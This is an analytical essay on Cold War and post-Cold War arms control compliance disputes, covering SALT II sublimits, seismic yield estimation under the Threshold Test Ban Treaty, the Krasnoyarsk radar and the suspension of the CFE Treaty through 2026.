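SALT II let each party test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from every existing one in its number of stages or type of fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them.

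The Soviet Union named the SS-24 missile as its one new type, then deployed the SS-25, a mobile missile with a single warhead. The United States called the SS-25 a forbidden second new type. In June 1985, the Soviet Union replied that the SS-25 was only the old SS-13, "modernized in strict accordance with the SALT II treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

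The main evidence against this answer is an American estimate that the SS-25 had 50 per cent more throw-weight than the SS-13, given in a newspaper account of a government report (Gertz, 1986). If the SS-13 carried 600 kilograms, to use an invented figure, the treaty would have allowed a modernised version to carry 630, but the estimate implies that the SS-25 carried 900. Small measurement errors can hardly explain a difference that large. But the estimate depends on the throw-weight of the SS-13, which the Soviet Union had first tested in the 1960s, and if American analysts had underestimated that figure, they would have exaggerated the increase.

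Soviet encryption made this harder to check. A missile on a test flight radios data, called telemetry, about its speed, engines and other systems to engineers on the ground. American listening stations intercepted Soviet telemetry, which was used to estimate quantities such as throw-weight. SALT II permitted encryption except when it impeded verification. The United States said that the Soviet Union was encrypting nearly everything. Soviet officials replied that they were withholding nothing that verification required, and asked which signals the Americans needed. The United States refused to tell them, because an answer would have revealed what its intelligence services could intercept and how they used it.

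Both positions were reasonable, and the rule gave no way to choose between them. Only the Americans could know whether encryption impeded their verification, and they could not prove it without revealing secrets.

Some American officials doubted the government's overall case. According to The Press's *Arms experts fault report* (1985), one called the December 1985 report a "political document" that did not give a balanced picture, but another thought some of the alleged violations might have military significance.

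### From interim restraint to the 131st bomber

Reagan had campaigned against SALT II in 1980, but in 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This policy of "interim restraint" became harder to follow in the mid-1980s, as new American submarines and bombers used up the room under the treaty's sublimits. In a June 1985 statement (Reagan Library 1985), he said he would dismantle an old Poseidon submarine when the next Trident submarine went to sea, to give the Soviet Union time to correct its violations. He also told the Defense Department to study a "proportionate response" in case the Soviet Union did not correct them. He continued the policy after 31 December 1985, when SALT II would have expired even if the Senate had approved it.

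The United States had to decide whether to retire launchers or exceed the sublimit when its next submarine, the *Nevada*, began sea trials, because SALT II counted a submarine's launchers from that point. The trials were due to begin on 28 May 1986. The year-end figures in Norris and colleagues imply that the United States had 1,198 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles before then. The *Nevada*'s 24 launchers would bring the total to 1,222, which was 22 over the sublimit of 1,200. Retiring one Poseidon submarine, which had 16 launchers, would leave the total at 1,206, still above the sublimit, while retiring two would bring it down to 1,190.

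On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would retire two Poseidon submarines because overhauling them was not worth the money, and that American forces would no longer follow SALT standards (Reagan Library, 1986). His reasons for dropping the standards were the SS-25 missile, the encryption of missile test data, the radar near Krasnoyarsk, a continuing Soviet build-up and slow progress in the arms talks. Only the first two were alleged violations of SALT II itself.

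Reagan left the Soviet Union a chance to change his mind. The United States would stay within SALT II's limits until late in the year, when the Air Force was due to equip its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, and he would take account of any constructive Soviet steps before then. The delay turned out to be almost exactly six months, the notice that the treaty required for withdrawal.

Reagan also argued that the limits were not worth much. They capped launchers, not warheads, and he said the Soviet Union had gone from about 7,000 ballistic missile warheads to over 9,000 since 1979 while staying under the two main missile sublimits. His critics could answer that the same sublimits were restraining the Soviet Union. Norris and colleagues estimate that it had 818 multiple-warhead launchers on land, two short of the 820 allowed, compared with 550 for the United States. Dropping the limits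 freed the Soviet Union to build more of the missiles that worried Washington most, although nobody could know whether it would.

Others wanted a narrower response. One of Reagan's options in the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* (December 1985) was to respond proportionately to the Soviet violations while still observing the treaty's other provisions. In an opinion article, *President’s Response to ‘Cheating’ Is Out of Proportion*, De Santis (1986) suspected that some officials hoped for a more intransigent Soviet Union.

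The decision was unpopular with the NATO allies and in Congress. In June the House of Representatives voted 256 to 145 for a non-binding resolution that the United States should keep to the sublimits as long as the Soviet Union did. In August it voted 225 to 186 to forbid spending on weapons that would exceed them, but the Senate agreed only to a non-binding request, and the final bill used the Senate's wording. At a special session of SALT II's consultative commission in July, the Americans proposed an interim arrangement under which they would not deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union had. The Soviet delegation rejected it.

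The sublimit that the United States then broke was the 1,320. It had 550 multiple-warhead launchers on land and 640 on submarines, so there was room for exactly 130 bombers with cruise missiles:

$$550 + 640 + 130 = 1{,}320$$

The 131st bomber made 1,321. The same sums for the Soviet Union, from the estimates in Norris and colleagues, show a party close to one sublimit and well inside another:

| | Sublimit | United States, late 1986 | Soviet Union, late 1986 |
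|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-warhead launchers on land | 820 | 550 | 818 |
| The same, plus those on submarines | 1,200 | 1,190 | 1,154 |
| The same, plus bombers with cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,321 | 1,194 |

The United States could have avoided the breach by retiring one more Poseidon submarine, which would have cut its total to 1,305 and left room for 15 more bombers. Officials had tentatively decided to do this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday*, but Reagan chose to go ahead without retiring the submarine.

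The two sides could also have disagreed about when the United States passed the limit. SALT II counted a converted bomber from the moment it left the conversion plant, and the 131st left its hangar in Texas on 12 November. Poindexter, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, had told Reagan beforehand that the United States would pass the limit at that point. But after the bomber left, the White House said publicly that it would not count until it joined its unit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Within SALT Limits* (1986). A later memorandum from Poindexter's office admitted that the choice of date was "somewhat arbitrary" and recommended one that would avoid NATO meetings in December. The bomber reached its base on 28 November. For those sixteen days, the United States was bending a SALT II definition, as it had accused the Soviet Union of doing.

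Soviet officials had said in May that they would no longer consider themselves bound either, but their response in November was mild. The Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that "nothing fatal will happen for our security" and that there was no reason to hurry. On 5 December the Soviet Union announced that it would keep to the limits "for the time being", while claiming every right to drop them.

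The Soviet Union seems to have kept its word for years. In the START negotiations, it declared that as of September 1990 it had 744 multiple-warhead launchers on land, 1,200 including those on submarines, and 1,299 when bombers with cruise missiles were also counted. All three numbers were within the SALT II sublimits, and the second equaled its limit. The Soviet total was 2,500, compared with 2,504 in 1979. A weak economy and the wish for a new treaty could also explain these numbers, so they don't show that SALT II was still restraining the Soviet Union. But the arms race that critics feared did not happen. The Soviet Union never dismantled the SS-25 force that Reagan had complained about, and by 1990 it had 288 of the missiles.

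### Measuring a 150-kiloton explosion

Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It barred underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and both governments said they would observe the limit from March 1976. In December 1985 Reagan found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The wording was weaker than for SALT II because nobody outside the Soviet Union could directly measure the size of a Soviet test.

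American analysts had to work from the seismic waves that each explosion sent through the earth. Stations thousands of kilometres away recorded the first waves to arrive, corrected for distance and averaged the results into a magnitude, written $m_b$. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield $Y$, the explosive energy in kilotons:

$$m_b = a + b\log_{10} Y$$

The slope $b$ is around 0.8, and the constant $a$ depends on the rock around the explosion and the earth beneath it. Analysts fit both numbers to tests whose yields they know. They can then use the formula to calculate the yield of another explosion from its magnitude.

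Magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, so small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. With a slope of 0.8, a magnitude error of 0.24 doubles or halves the estimate. Variations in the rock, the depth of the bomb and the condition of the instruments could easily produce an error that large. In the mid-1980s American analysts generally put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, meaning they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true yield lay between half and double the estimate. An estimate of 200 kilotons was therefore consistent with a true yield anywhere from 100 to 400.

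One such estimate proves very little. Suppose that a country explodes twenty bombs of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, and that each estimate has an independent random error of this size. About ten of the tests will appear to break the limit, and there is about a 93 per cent chance that at least one will appear to exceed 225 kilotons. The treaty's negotiators had also recognised that designers can't predict yields perfectly, and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

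Analysts can reduce random errors by averaging over many tests, but this doesn't help if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. American seismologists had calibrated their formula mostly in Nevada, where the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, stood on older and colder ground that lets the waves through more easily, so the same bomb produced a magnitude roughly 0.3 to 0.4 larger there.

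If the difference were 0.35 magnitude units, an analyst who used the Nevada formula unchanged would estimate a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 410 kilotons. Subtracting only 0.2 to correct for the difference would still give an estimate of about 230 kilotons. A series of legal tests would then look like a pattern of violations.

The American government corrected its estimates of Soviet yields, but some seismologists outside the government, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, argued that the correction was too small. In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency adopted a larger one, which reduced its estimates by roughly a fifth. The directive of early 1987 in the Office of the Historian's collection kept the finding of a likely violation "with our existing knowledge" but ordered further studies, with a preliminary report due by 17 April. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment,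 which advised the US Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with observance of the 150-kiloton limit.

Ratifying the 1974 treaty might have settled the matter earlier. After ratification, the two governments were to exchange geological data and the yields of some past explosions, so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's test sites. The Reagan administration opposed ratification because it could not verify the limit well enough, partly for lack of that data. Soviet officials denied any violation and urged the United States to ratify. American officials replied that yields reported by the Soviet Union proved nothing unless American instruments could check them.

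The two governments resolved this by measuring each other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists attended a test in Nevada on 17 August and American scientists attended one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans brought a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments on the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, and scientists calculate the yield from that speed, to within about 30 per cent by the American government's estimate. Seismologists could then compare an independently measured yield at Semipalatinsk with the explosion's seismic magnitude, which let them test the correction they had been arguing about.

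New verification protocols followed in June 1990. For any planned test above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield at the site with cables or use seismic stations inside the testing country. For those above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and it entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so the United States never used the protocol on a Soviet explosion. Throughout the dispute, the United States observed the limit that it accused the Soviet Union of breaking.

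### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction in the summer of 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 800 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

The rule was meant to lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to set up a nationwide missile defence. If a radar that warns of incoming missiles stands inland, it can also help guide the interceptors that shoot them down. Interceptors are fairly quick to build but large radars take years, so a state that already had its radars in the right places could set up a nationwide defence much faster than its rival expected.

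Soviet officials said the radar would track satellites and other objects in space. The treaty exempted radars built for that purpose, so if they were right there was no violation. They also said the radar's function would become clear once it was operating. American analysts replied that its design was almost the same as that of known Soviet early-warning radars, and that its direction suited missile warning better than space tracking. The Soviet Union in turn accused the United States over its large new radars in Greenland and Britain, which were also not on the edge of American territory. American officials said they were only modernising radars that the treaty allowed the United States to keep.

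The American evidence was much stronger than in the test-ban dispute. Neither government disputed the radar's location or direction, which satellites could photograph. They disagreed only about its purpose. The United States also did not need to wait for the radar to be switched on, because the foundations had already fixed its location and direction.

The directive of early 1987 graded the American complaints about Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty by the strength of the evidence. It called the radar a violation without qualification and said that the Soviet Union had "probably" broken the ban on testing air-defence equipment against missiles. It described the evidence on mobile components as ambiguous, and the evidence on the capabilities of newer air-defence missiles as insufficient for any judgment. Such distinctions are useful because an accuser that claims equal certainty about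 everything makes its strongest case less persuasive. The directive still used all of these complaints, including the weak ones, to suggest that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence.

The administration had to decide separately whether to call the radar a material breach. Time's *A report on arms infractions* reports that a presidential advisory panel had already alleged "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements that the Soviet Union had joined. The administration's own reports called the radar a violation but not a material breach. If the president had formally declared a material breach, he would have been claiming the right to suspend or end the ABM Treaty, and people would have expected him to use it.

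Some officials and senators thought Reagan should suspend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. They argued that the rule on siting radars was an important part of the treaty, and that a serious violation with no formal consequence might encourage others. Many of them also wanted fewer restrictions on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research programme on missile defence. Opponents pointed out that the radar was years from operating and added little to Soviet defences by itself. The treaty still prevented the Soviet Union from building the nationwide system that Washington feared, and the United States had no defence of its own ready to deploy. Suspending the treaty would therefore have removed a limit on the Soviet Union and gained the United States very little.

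Reagan never declared a material breach. After a formal review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States said that it would have to consider doing so and that it reserved its rights. This statement made it harder for Moscow to claim later that the United States had acquiesced in the violation. Washington also said that it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar.

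The Soviet position had already begun to soften under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1987 he let American congressmen visit the site, where they found a half-finished building, and a month later his government halted construction. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the treaty, and dismantling began in 1990. De Santis had written in 1986 that no one, including Reagan, expected the Soviet Union to admit cheating on its SALT obligations. The Soviet Union never admitted to that, but it did admit everything the United States had alleged about the radar site.

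The Soviet Union appears to have put the radar at an illegal site mostly to save money. Soviet planners wanted to close a gap in their warning of missiles from the north-east. Building at a legal site, on frozen ground in the far north, would have been slower and much more expensive, so they chose a place near a railway and a large city. The Americans were right that the radar was illegal, but probably wrong to see it as part of a plan to defend the whole country.

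### Why the responses differed

| | SALT II | 150-kiloton limit | Krasnoyarsk radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status in the mid-1980s | Signed, never ratified, expiry date passed | Signed, not yet ratified | In force |
| Evidence | Fairly strong on the SS-25, disputed on encryption and bombers | Weak for any single test, and biased for the whole series | Clear on location and direction |
| American response | Six months' warning, then an end to observance | Observance, studies and a demand for better verification | Observance, protest, and no new strategic treaty until the matter was settled |
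| Outcome | The SS-25 stayed; both sides later negotiated START | Joint measurements and new protocols | Admission and dismantling |

The evidence of a violation was strongest for the radar, yet the United States kept the ABM Treaty and dropped SALT II, where the Soviet Union had at least an arguable defence. The strength of the evidence therefore did not decide the American response.

The sacrifices each agreement was about to require of the United States explain the pattern better. By late 1986, the SALT II sublimits would have required it to give up a working submarine to make room for new bombers. The 150-kiloton limit and the ABM Treaty required no comparable sacrifice that year. SALT II was also the easiest to leave, since it had no legal force and Reagan had never liked it. He was willing to give up something for it, since he dismantled a submarine in 1985 to stay within the limits.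 But a Soviet official could reasonably have suspected that the violations were partly an excuse, and so would have had less reason to correct them.

The American response to the radar looks like the most successful of the three, because the United States kept the treaty's benefits and still got the violation reversed, though it is harder to say how much the response contributed to the reversal. The Soviet Union kept building the radar through four years of American protests. It stopped only after Gorbachev had decided that he wanted a new strategic treaty and needed the ABM Treaty to restrain Reagan's missile defence programme. The American refusal to sign a new treaty gave him a reason to give up the radar. An earlier Soviet leader, who wanted a new treaty less, might have finished it.

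## The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, 1990 to 2023

The disputes of the 1980s each involved two governments, but the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) had 22 signatories and, after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up, 30 parties. A state that stopped performing the treaty therefore had to decide which of the other parties to stop performing it towards. Russia suspended the treaty towards all of them in 2007. In 2011 the United States and its allies stopped performing some of their duties towards Russia alone. After Russia withdrew in 2023, almost all the remaining parties suspended the treaty towards each other.

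### Ceilings, zones and inspections

Sixteen NATO members and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. They wanted to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe much harder to launch. The treaty set equal ceilings on each side's heavy weapons. The Soviet Union had far more of these than NATO, so the eastern group would have to give up more.

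The treaty set the same ceilings for each group between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993). The members of each group divided its allowance among themselves. No state could have more than about a third of the two groups' combined total, or 13,300 of the 40,000 tanks.

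The treaty also had sublimits on where each group could keep its tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery. The zones were nested around Germany, each containing the one before. For tanks in active units, as opposed to those in storage, the limits were:

| Zone | Tanks in active units, per group |
|---|---|
| Germany, the Low Countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | 7,500 |
| The same, plus Denmark, France, Italy, Britain and the western Soviet Union | 10,300 |
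| The same, plus Spain, Portugal and the Soviet districts around Moscow and the Volga | 11,800 |
| The whole treaty area | 16,500 |

A group with fewer than 7,500 tanks in the innermost zone could station the difference in the next zone out, but it could not move tanks inward to exceed 7,500 in the innermost zone.

Each group could keep at most 4,700 tanks in active units on the flanks, the difference between the last two rows. The flanks were the northern and southern edges of the treaty area: Norway, Iceland, Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, part of Turkey, and four Soviet military districts, including Leningrad and the North Caucasus. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, the negotiators worried that one alliance might attack around the other's edge. Without a flank sublimit, the Soviet Union could have moved tanks from central Europe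 to the Norwegian or Turkish border and stayed within its total.

Every year each party sent all the others detailed data on its forces and their locations, and it gave notice of important changes in between. Each party also had to accept on-site inspections, and the parties carried out about 6,000 through 2008. Complaints went to the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, which decided by consensus. Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, gives estimates of 50,000 to more than 70,000 weapons removed under this system, depending on the period.

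### Russia's complaint about the flanks

The Soviet Union dissolved before the treaty entered into force in November 1992, and its successors divided the Soviet allowance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* gives Russia's share for active units in the Leningrad and North Caucasus districts as 700 tanks, 580 armoured vehicles and 1,280 pieces of artillery, and calls this more than adequate in peacetime. But the North Caucasus, once one of the less important parts of the Soviet Union, was now Russia's southern border, next to civil wars in Georgia and Azerbaijan. From 1994 Russia was also fighting a war in Chechnya, inside the zone. An analysis from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, acknowledges that the Soviet collapse had put Russia and Ukraine at a disadvantage.

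Russia had been asking for a change since early 1993. The other parties were reluctant to reopen the treaty, because some eastern European states disliked other parts of it and might have asked for changes too. Russia then sent more equipment to the Caucasus than the treaty allowed. In January 1996 it reported 4,397 armoured vehicles across the old Soviet flank, while the treaty allowed 580 in active units in the two districts and 800 in storage near Leningrad. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Russian troops in Moldova, Georgia and Armenia also counted towards the flank, but Russia was clearly far over its limit.

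NATO governments did not accept all of Russia's claims. But they agreed that the new borders, and Russia's low limit for armoured vehicles, raised legitimate questions, as the State Department explained in the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). In May 1996 all 30 parties agreed on the Flank Document, which is reproduced in FAS's *Addendum to Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Related Documents* (1996), a collection from the Federation of American Scientists. It did three main things:

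- It redrew the map. Several Russian regions, including Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan, and Ukraine's Odessa region moved out of the flank zone into zones with looser limits. The flank numbers stayed the same but covered less land.
- It gave Russia until 31 May 1999 to comply. By then Russia could have no more than 1,800 tanks, 3,700 armoured vehicles and 2,400 pieces of artillery in the whole of the old zone. Until then it could not exceed the levels of January 1996.
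- It required more openness. Russia had to report on the old zone every six months and accept up to ten extra inspections a year.

A critic could say that the deal rewarded Russia for breaking a limit by loosening it. But the deal gave NATO governments a freeze and extra inspections, and without the prospect of relief, Russia might have left the treaty or stayed over the limit. The United States also protected its legal position by maintaining that Russia was still exceeding its flank limits in the meantime, despite the new deadline.

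The Flank Document only postponed the larger dispute over the treaty's zones. When Russia approved the document in May 1997, it told the Dutch government, the treaty's depositary, that national ceilings should replace the zones. Poland objected that Russia was making its observance of the flank levels depend on other concessions. Both notes are in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Final document of the first conference*.

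### The adapted treaty and the troops in Georgia and Moldova

By then NATO had decided to admit former members of the Warsaw Pact. If Poland joined, its tanks would still count towards the eastern group's ceiling, alongside Russia's, so NATO's members together could exceed the limit for one group. The original treaty also had no provision for new parties to join.

At a summit in Istanbul in November 1999, the parties adopted a revised text, usually called the Adapted CFE Treaty. It would have replaced the limits on the two groups and the zones with a ceiling for each country's forces and another for each country's territory. It would also have opened the treaty to other European states. Foreign forces would have needed the host country's explicit consent or a UN Security Council resolution. At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its remaining forces from Moldova and Georgia.

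All 30 parties had to ratify the adapted treaty. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified it, although Ukraine never deposited its ratification. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia had carried out its promises about its troops in Moldova and Georgia. Russia reduced its munitions stocks in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006, but some forces remained in or near breakaway regions of both countries.

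Russia argued that its promises were political and not part of the adapted treaty, and that NATO had no right to make ratification depend on them. It also pointed out that the allies had made a political commitment in Istanbul to speed up ratification. But if such promises did not strictly bind Russia, the same was true of the allies' commitment. Georgia and Moldova also had an argument under the original treaty. It lets members of a group spread their active units around the group's zones only if no party stations forces on another party's territory without that party's agreement. Moldova had told the depositary in 1997 that it did not accept foreign forces on its soil.

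Meanwhile, the 1990 treaty remained in force, with its two groups of states and its flank limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia were not parties to the treaty when they joined NATO in 2004, so no CFE limit applied to forces on their territory.

### Russia suspends

President Putin said in April 2007 that Russia might suspend the treaty, during a quarrel over American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. At a conference of the parties in June, Russia made six demands, including lower total holdings for NATO members and at least temporary application of the adapted treaty. None won full support. On 14 July Russia gave notice that it would suspend the treaty and the Flank Document after 150 days, on 12 December.

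Russia's grievances were largely the same as in the previous decade. *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) lists the stalled ratification, the four new NATO members not covered by the treaty's limits, and the restrictions on Russia's flanks.

These were real complaints, but it was hard to find a breach of the treaty in them, because the text the allies were refusing to ratify was a different one. In April, *Russia "Suspends" Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, had found no legal basis for suspension. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend a treaty if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent, but the CFE Treaty had only a withdrawal clause. Article 60 of the convention also allows suspension after a material breach, but missile interceptors were not among the five kinds of equipment that the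 CFE Treaty limited.

Six governments formally objected to Russia's suspension, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The United States said that Russia's obligations "continue in force", and Britain and Türkiye reserved the right to treat the suspension itself as a material breach.

In its July 2008 reply, Russia made a legal argument that did not depend on any Western breach. Article XIX let a party withdraw on 150 days' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia reasoned that the right to withdraw included a lesser right to suspend observance temporarily, on the same grounds and with the same notice, which it had given. This reading has some support, since the legal analysis of Ukraine's mine-ban suspension accepts much the same principle.

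Suspension differs in kind from withdrawal, however, because a state that withdraws gives up its rights along with its duties. Russia stopped sending detailed data and notices and ended its inspection activities, but it kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group, and the allies went on sending it their own data for four more years. If the right to withdraw includes a right to suspend in this way, a party can drop its own duties and still receive what others owe it, which the negotiators are unlikely to have intended.

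Russia could also have argued under Article 62 that circumstances had changed. It had good evidence for this. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, several of its members had joined NATO, and the preamble of the 1999 agreement described all the parties as "conscious of the fundamental changes" in Europe since 1990. But the original treaty provided for a conference if a state wanted to leave its group or join the other, so the negotiators had foreseen changes of alliance to some extent. In May 1996, long after the Pact dissolved, all the parties, including Russia, also agreed to observe every provision of the old treaty until a new one replaced it. The larger allied total seems to have mattered less militarily than Russia suggested. Graef said in 2023 that the overall ceilings were still far above the amount of equipment that existed.

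### A response aimed at one party

For four years the allies protested but continued to observe the whole treaty, even towards Russia, hoping Russia would return to compliance. Russia still provided totals for its holdings as a gesture of goodwill, and in 2010 and 2011 the parties and the newer NATO members held informal talks on a way forward. The talks failed over disputes about Georgia and Moldova, which had become harder to settle after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008.

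On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would no longer send Russia its annual data or notices, or accept Russian inspections. Britain, the Netherlands and other NATO members did the same, and Moldova followed in December. The measures were to last as long as Russia failed to meet its own obligations. Britain said it hoped to encourage Russia to return, and the United States later described such steps as lawful countermeasures.

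The allies performed all their duties towards the other parties and stayed within the numerical limits. They had little alternative to keeping the limits, although the notes present this as a choice. A government can withhold its data from Russia alone, and it can turn away a Russian inspector while admitting a Ukrainian one. But, as in the example of the ten-state missile ban, it cannot exceed a ceiling towards one party alone. A party to a treaty with many members can therefore withhold verification from one of them much more easily than it can lift a limit.

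The measures did not bring Russia back. It lost access to the official allied data, but the measures came four years late, and Russia had already shown it was willing to do without most of the treaty. It left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea. The other 29 parties kept inspecting one another and exchanging data for eight more years.

### Poland, Belarus and the data

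Observing the treaty with every party except Russia could keep data from Russia only if the others did not pass it on. Western governments had long suspected Belarus, Russia's closest ally, of sharing whatever it received with Moscow, according to Just Security's *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE*. If they were right, Russia still got the data after the 2011 measures, but through Belarus.

The treaty had no strong protection against Belarus sharing treaty information with Russia. It required the Joint Consultative Group to work out measures to ensure that parties used the information only for the treaty's purposes. But the group decided by consensus, so Belarus could block any measure, as could Russia until it left the group in 2015. Russia also remained a party to the treaty until November 2023, so Belarus could have argued that it was sharing information with another party.

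The problem became urgent in 2022, when Russia used Belarusian territory to invade Ukraine. That June, Belarus said it was ready to resume verification. NATO members then had to choose between admitting inspectors from a country that was helping to wage the war and denying an inspection to a party that was still meeting its obligations under the treaty.

On 21 March 2023 Poland stopped applying about ten of the treaty's provisions towards Belarus, including those on data exchange and inspections, because Belarus had taken part in the aggression against Ukraine. It continued to apply them towards the other parties. According to Belarusian legislators, the Czech Republic had told Belarus in August 2022 that it was suspending its obligations.

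Belarus responded in October 2023 by suspending the whole treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic, while promising to perform it "properly and in good faith" towards the other parties. It cited Article 60, which on its face was a more orthodox legal claim than Poland's, because refusing data and inspections plausibly violates an essential provision. Poland's stated reason was a war against a third country, not a Belarusian breach of the CFE Treaty. Poland could have called its step a countermeasure against that war, but Ukraine was the direct victim, and whether other states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf is disputed. Poland formally objected to the Belarusian suspension in November.

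Belarus also complained about Polish troop numbers. A separate political agreement of 1992 had limited the number of troops each party could keep in Europe. Rosa Hernández reports in *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty* (2023) that a Belarusian defence official gave Poland's limit as 234,000, while Poland was planning an army of 300,000, including 50,000 territorial troops.

Poland's measure could not fully keep information about forces in Poland from reaching Russia. Poland withheld its own data from Belarus, but each party reports its own equipment wherever in Europe it is, so the United States was presumably still telling Belarus about American forces in Poland. A senior American official said in 2023 that the United States was still meeting its obligations towards Belarus. To deny Russia the information, all the allies would have had to stop sending data to Belarus, and perhaps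 to any other party that might pass it on.

### Withdrawal, and suspension by nearly everyone

Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023. It repeated its complaints about NATO enlargement and the adapted treaty, and called Finland's recent entry into NATO the last straw. The notice took effect on 7 November, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty for "as long as necessary".

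In a statement that day, the White House said that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine had together altered circumstances essential to the parties' consent. It announced that the United States would suspend its obligations towards every other party from 7 December. In its formal note to the depositary, the United States said it was acting "in light of a fundamental change of circumstances". Belgium's note similarly cited two essential circumstances that "have fundamentally changed since its conclusion": stability in Europe and the reciprocity that had depended on Russia's participation. Neither note gave a breach as the ground for suspension.

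Article 62 made sense as the legal basis because Russia had used its right under the treaty to withdraw and was no longer a party after 7 November. The allies also wanted to suspend the treaty among themselves and towards states such as Armenia and Kazakhstan, which had done nothing wrong. A change of circumstances can release a party from its obligations to all the others, whereas a claim based on breach is poorly suited to that aim.

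The argument has weaknesses. The treaty's withdrawal clause shows that the parties foresaw withdrawal, and its preamble mentions the need to prevent war in Europe. The United States answered in its note that nobody in 1990 had foreseen a full-scale invasion of one party by another, and it relied on the invasion and the withdrawal together. No court has ruled on the argument, but the depositary's record contains no objection to any of the allied suspensions. Portugal gave notice that it intended to suspend, waited the three months that the Vienna Convention prescribes, and reported that no party had objected.

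Other governments suspended observance on different timetables. Bulgaria cited special urgency and did so at once. The United States, France and Britain waited a month, and Canada and Belgium waited three. Germany and Denmark waited 150 days, the notice the treaty required for withdrawal. Germany's note also used the language of the withdrawal clause, citing extraordinary events and its "supreme interests". This approach is close to Russia's 2008 argument that a right to leave includes a right to suspend. Poland formally notified the depositary only in June 2024, with effect from twelve days earlier.

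The allies could have withdrawn from the treaty instead of suspending it. France, Italy and the United States wrote that they chose suspension so that performance might one day resume. Just Security adds that NATO may have lacked a consensus for withdrawal. Türkiye still valued the treaty's principles, including the flank limits, while Poland said it might later withdraw.

The benefits of the suspension are less obvious. The White House said the suspension would lift restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises. But Germany announced it would keep to its national ceilings, and if the overall ceilings were as generous as Graef says, few allies needed more room, though he named Poland as a possible exception. Just Security argues that, after fifteen years of Russian non-performance, Belarus was the deciding factor, because suspending the treaty towards all parties let NATO members refuse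 Belarusian requests without breaking their obligations.

Suspending the treaty meant losing a reliable view of other countries' forces. Rosa Hernández lists Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Moldova among the states whose militaries inspectors could verify under the treaty. Some allies said they would keep exchanging data voluntarily with like-minded partners. The Vienna Document, a separate political arrangement, still provides for data exchanges and inspections across Europe, but Russia has stopped taking part in both the exchanges and the inspections.

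### The treaty in 2026

The CFE Treaty has never ended, and Russia is the only state to have left it. Belarus extended its suspension to all parties in June 2024. Moldova gave notice of its own suspension the same month, and Kazakhstan followed in December 2025. By August 2026, all 29 remaining parties except Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine had notified the depositary of a suspension. Ukraine had in practice stopped applying the treaty when Russia invaded in 2022.

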